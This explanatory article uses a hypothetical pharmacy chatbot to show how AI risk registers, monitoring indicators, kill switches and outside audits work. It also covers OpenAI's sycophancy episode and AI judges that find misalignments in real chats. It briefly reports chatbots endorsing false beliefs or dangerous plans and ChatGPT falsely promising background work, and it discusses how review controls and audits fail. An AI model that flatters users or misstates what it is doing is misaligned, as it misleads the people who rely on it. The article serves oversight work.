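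OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had nothing equivalent to a register entry for it and no test. An entry might have listed training on user ratings as the cause, the chatbot's endorsement of a false belief or dangerous plan as the event, and the user who acts on it as the person harmed. A tester could then have sent the chatbot several hundred such beliefs and plans and counted how many it endorsed. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the idea of testing for it was available.

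In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' objections. That is easier to see afterwards, since testers may find any new tone slightly off and a company that stopped for every such remark would seldom release anything. A workable rule would be to hold the launch until somebody has turned the objection into a test and run it.

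OpenAI's own changes went further. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an optional early trial with volunteers. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which would let companies that depend on its models know when to retest.

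### Finding risks that nobody listed

OpenAI had an earlier warning in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A support team that counts only complaints would have missed these messages, because the senders were delighted. The pharmacy's support staff should likewise pass on praise such as "Your pharmacist told me I didn't need to see my doctor."

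Near misses are useful because they reveal a fault before it hurts anybody. If a customer notices an impossible dose and calls, the pharmacist who answers should record it even though no child took the medicine. After an incident, the reviewers should ask which row of the register should have covered it, and add one if none exists. The pharmacy can also have someone read a random sample of chats each month without a checklist, though a sample small enough to read will contain few rare problems.

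AI systems can read far more conversations than human reviewers can. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains how OpenAI uses AI judges to find problems in past conversations without a list of faults to look for. The judges look for signs that the user's mood got worse, check whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it, and group the problems into themes. They read only the chats of users whose settings allow it.

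Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and got code that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the conversations alone. On a labelled test set, more capable judges found problems more accurately, and their severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

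"Twice as likely" is a modest improvement if violations are rare. If 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, 98 of every 100 conversations with a worsening mood would still contain none. A search that starts from unhappiness will also tend to miss sycophancy and R1, because many users enjoy flattery and a father who gets a wrong dose in a friendly tone has no reason to be upset. The pharmacy should have its AI readers examine a random sample of conversations with contented customers as well.

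### A few indicators and someone who may act

Between tests, the pharmacy needs figures that show problems within hours or days. Two figures for each pairing are enough to start with, one showing whether the control is running and the other showing whether it still works. The alarm levels here are invented.

| Pairing | Alarm if the control isn't running | Alarm if it no longer works | Who may act, and how |
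|---|---|---|---|
| R1, human review | A draft has waited 15 minutes | Pharmacists stop under 80% of planted wrong doses over 20 days | Chief pharmacist: the assistant stops giving doses and shows a phone number |
| R2, blocking | Blocks in an hour fall below half the usual number, or exceed twice that number | The filter stops under 90% of harmful answers in the weekly test | Head of safety engineering: the assistant stops discussing commonly misused medicines |
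| R3, disclosure | The notice is missing from 0.1% of medicine answers | Over 15% of surveyed customers think a pharmacist answered | Product manager: the assistant answers only delivery questions |
| R4, escalation | Two flagged cases in an hour wait over two minutes | Responders reach under 75% of staged cases in five minutes | Head of patient safety: chats show the crisis line at once and promise no responder |
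| R5, logging | One lookup by the scripted account is missing from the log | The alert comes after the account has completed a customer's record | Head of security: the assistant loses access to order records |

The number of blocks appears under R2 only because a sudden change in it is a good reason to look at the filter.

Each added indicator can raise false alarms, so more indicators aren't always better. If the pharmacy checks ten indicators once a day and each raises a false alarm one day in 100, staff get one false alarm every ten days on average. With 100 indicators, they would get one a day on average and would soon start ignoring the alarms.

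Each person in the last column needs written permission to act without a meeting, and a deputy for nights and weekends. An owner may hesitate to switch off their own feature, so the manager on call should be able to do it too. The pharmacy should practise each switch-off at a quiet hour to check that it works.

### One entry before and after an incident

Suppose the vendor releases a new model that writes some doses in words, such as "two sachets" instead of "500 mg". The software that selects dosing answers for review looks for a number followed by a unit, so it no longer recognises 600 of the day's 20,000 dosing answers, and those 600 reach customers without review. The pharmacy repeats its test of R1 after the update, and the pharmacists stop as many planted errors as before.

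On the ninth day, a mother phones to ask whether two sachets is the right dose for her four-year-old. It isn't, and she hasn't given them to the child. If 1 percent of the unreviewed answers were wrong, 54 answers with a wrong dose reached customers in those nine days. With the usual review, about 13 would have reached them.

The test missed the fault because the planted drafts entered the pharmacists' queue directly, after the point where the software failed. The pharmacy revises the entry like this:

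| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wrong leaflet or wrong age band | The same, plus: the software fails to recognise a dose written in words |
| Event | An answer gives a dose above the leaflet's maximum | Unchanged, so that counts remain comparable |
| Threshold | Pharmacists check the 1,000 most doubtful drafts that contain a number and a unit | Pharmacists check the 1,000 most doubtful drafts that tell someone how much to take, in any wording |
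| Claim | Stops 76% of all wrong doses | Stops 70%, until a month of new tests supports a higher figure |
| Test | Plant wrong doses in the pharmacists' queue | Plant them before the selection software, half of them in words |
| Residual risk | About 47 wrong doses a day | About 60 a day, which a named director accepts for one month |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Chief pharmacist, whom the engineers must tell about every model update |

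The pharmacy keeps the old version with its dates. Without it, nobody could later tell that the register showed 76 percent while some doses went out without review.

### Outside checks in December 2026

The two main American schemes for outside audits cover companies that develop the most advanced models. They don't cover a pharmacy that rents one, though they may cover its vendor.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing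 power. It requires them to hire a competent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on compliance, material deviations and internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit verifies whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so a wrong dose for one child falls outside it.

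The White House accord is voluntary but starts sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted four layers of oversight on September 29: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first committee meeting on compliance. The list includes no deadline for an auditor to finish.

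Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The Illinois bill partly fills it with rules on fees and financial interests.

Desai wants audit reports to state their scope, methods, exclusions and conflicts of interest. An auditor of the pharmacy's register could ask for:

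- every version of a row, with dates and the reason for each change
- the pass mark and proof that somebody set it before the test
- the test cases and raw counts, including failed tests and what followed
- the times of recent alarms and of the responses to them
- the support inbox, from which the auditor picks 20 complaints and checks whether the register covers each one

The last request matters most for finding missing risks, because a register can't show what its authors left out.

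Critics argue that audits often reward tidy paperwork. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit can comply with the law but assess bias incompletely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It recommends combining standard evidence with professional judgement so that audits don't become "gameable box-ticking".

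The pharmacy's incident shows that an audit can give false assurance even when everybody is honest. An auditor who inspected R1's records during those nine days would have found a dated test, a pass mark and a passing result. The auditor would have found the fault only by typing dosing questions into the chat window and checking whether the selection software recognised each answer as a dose.
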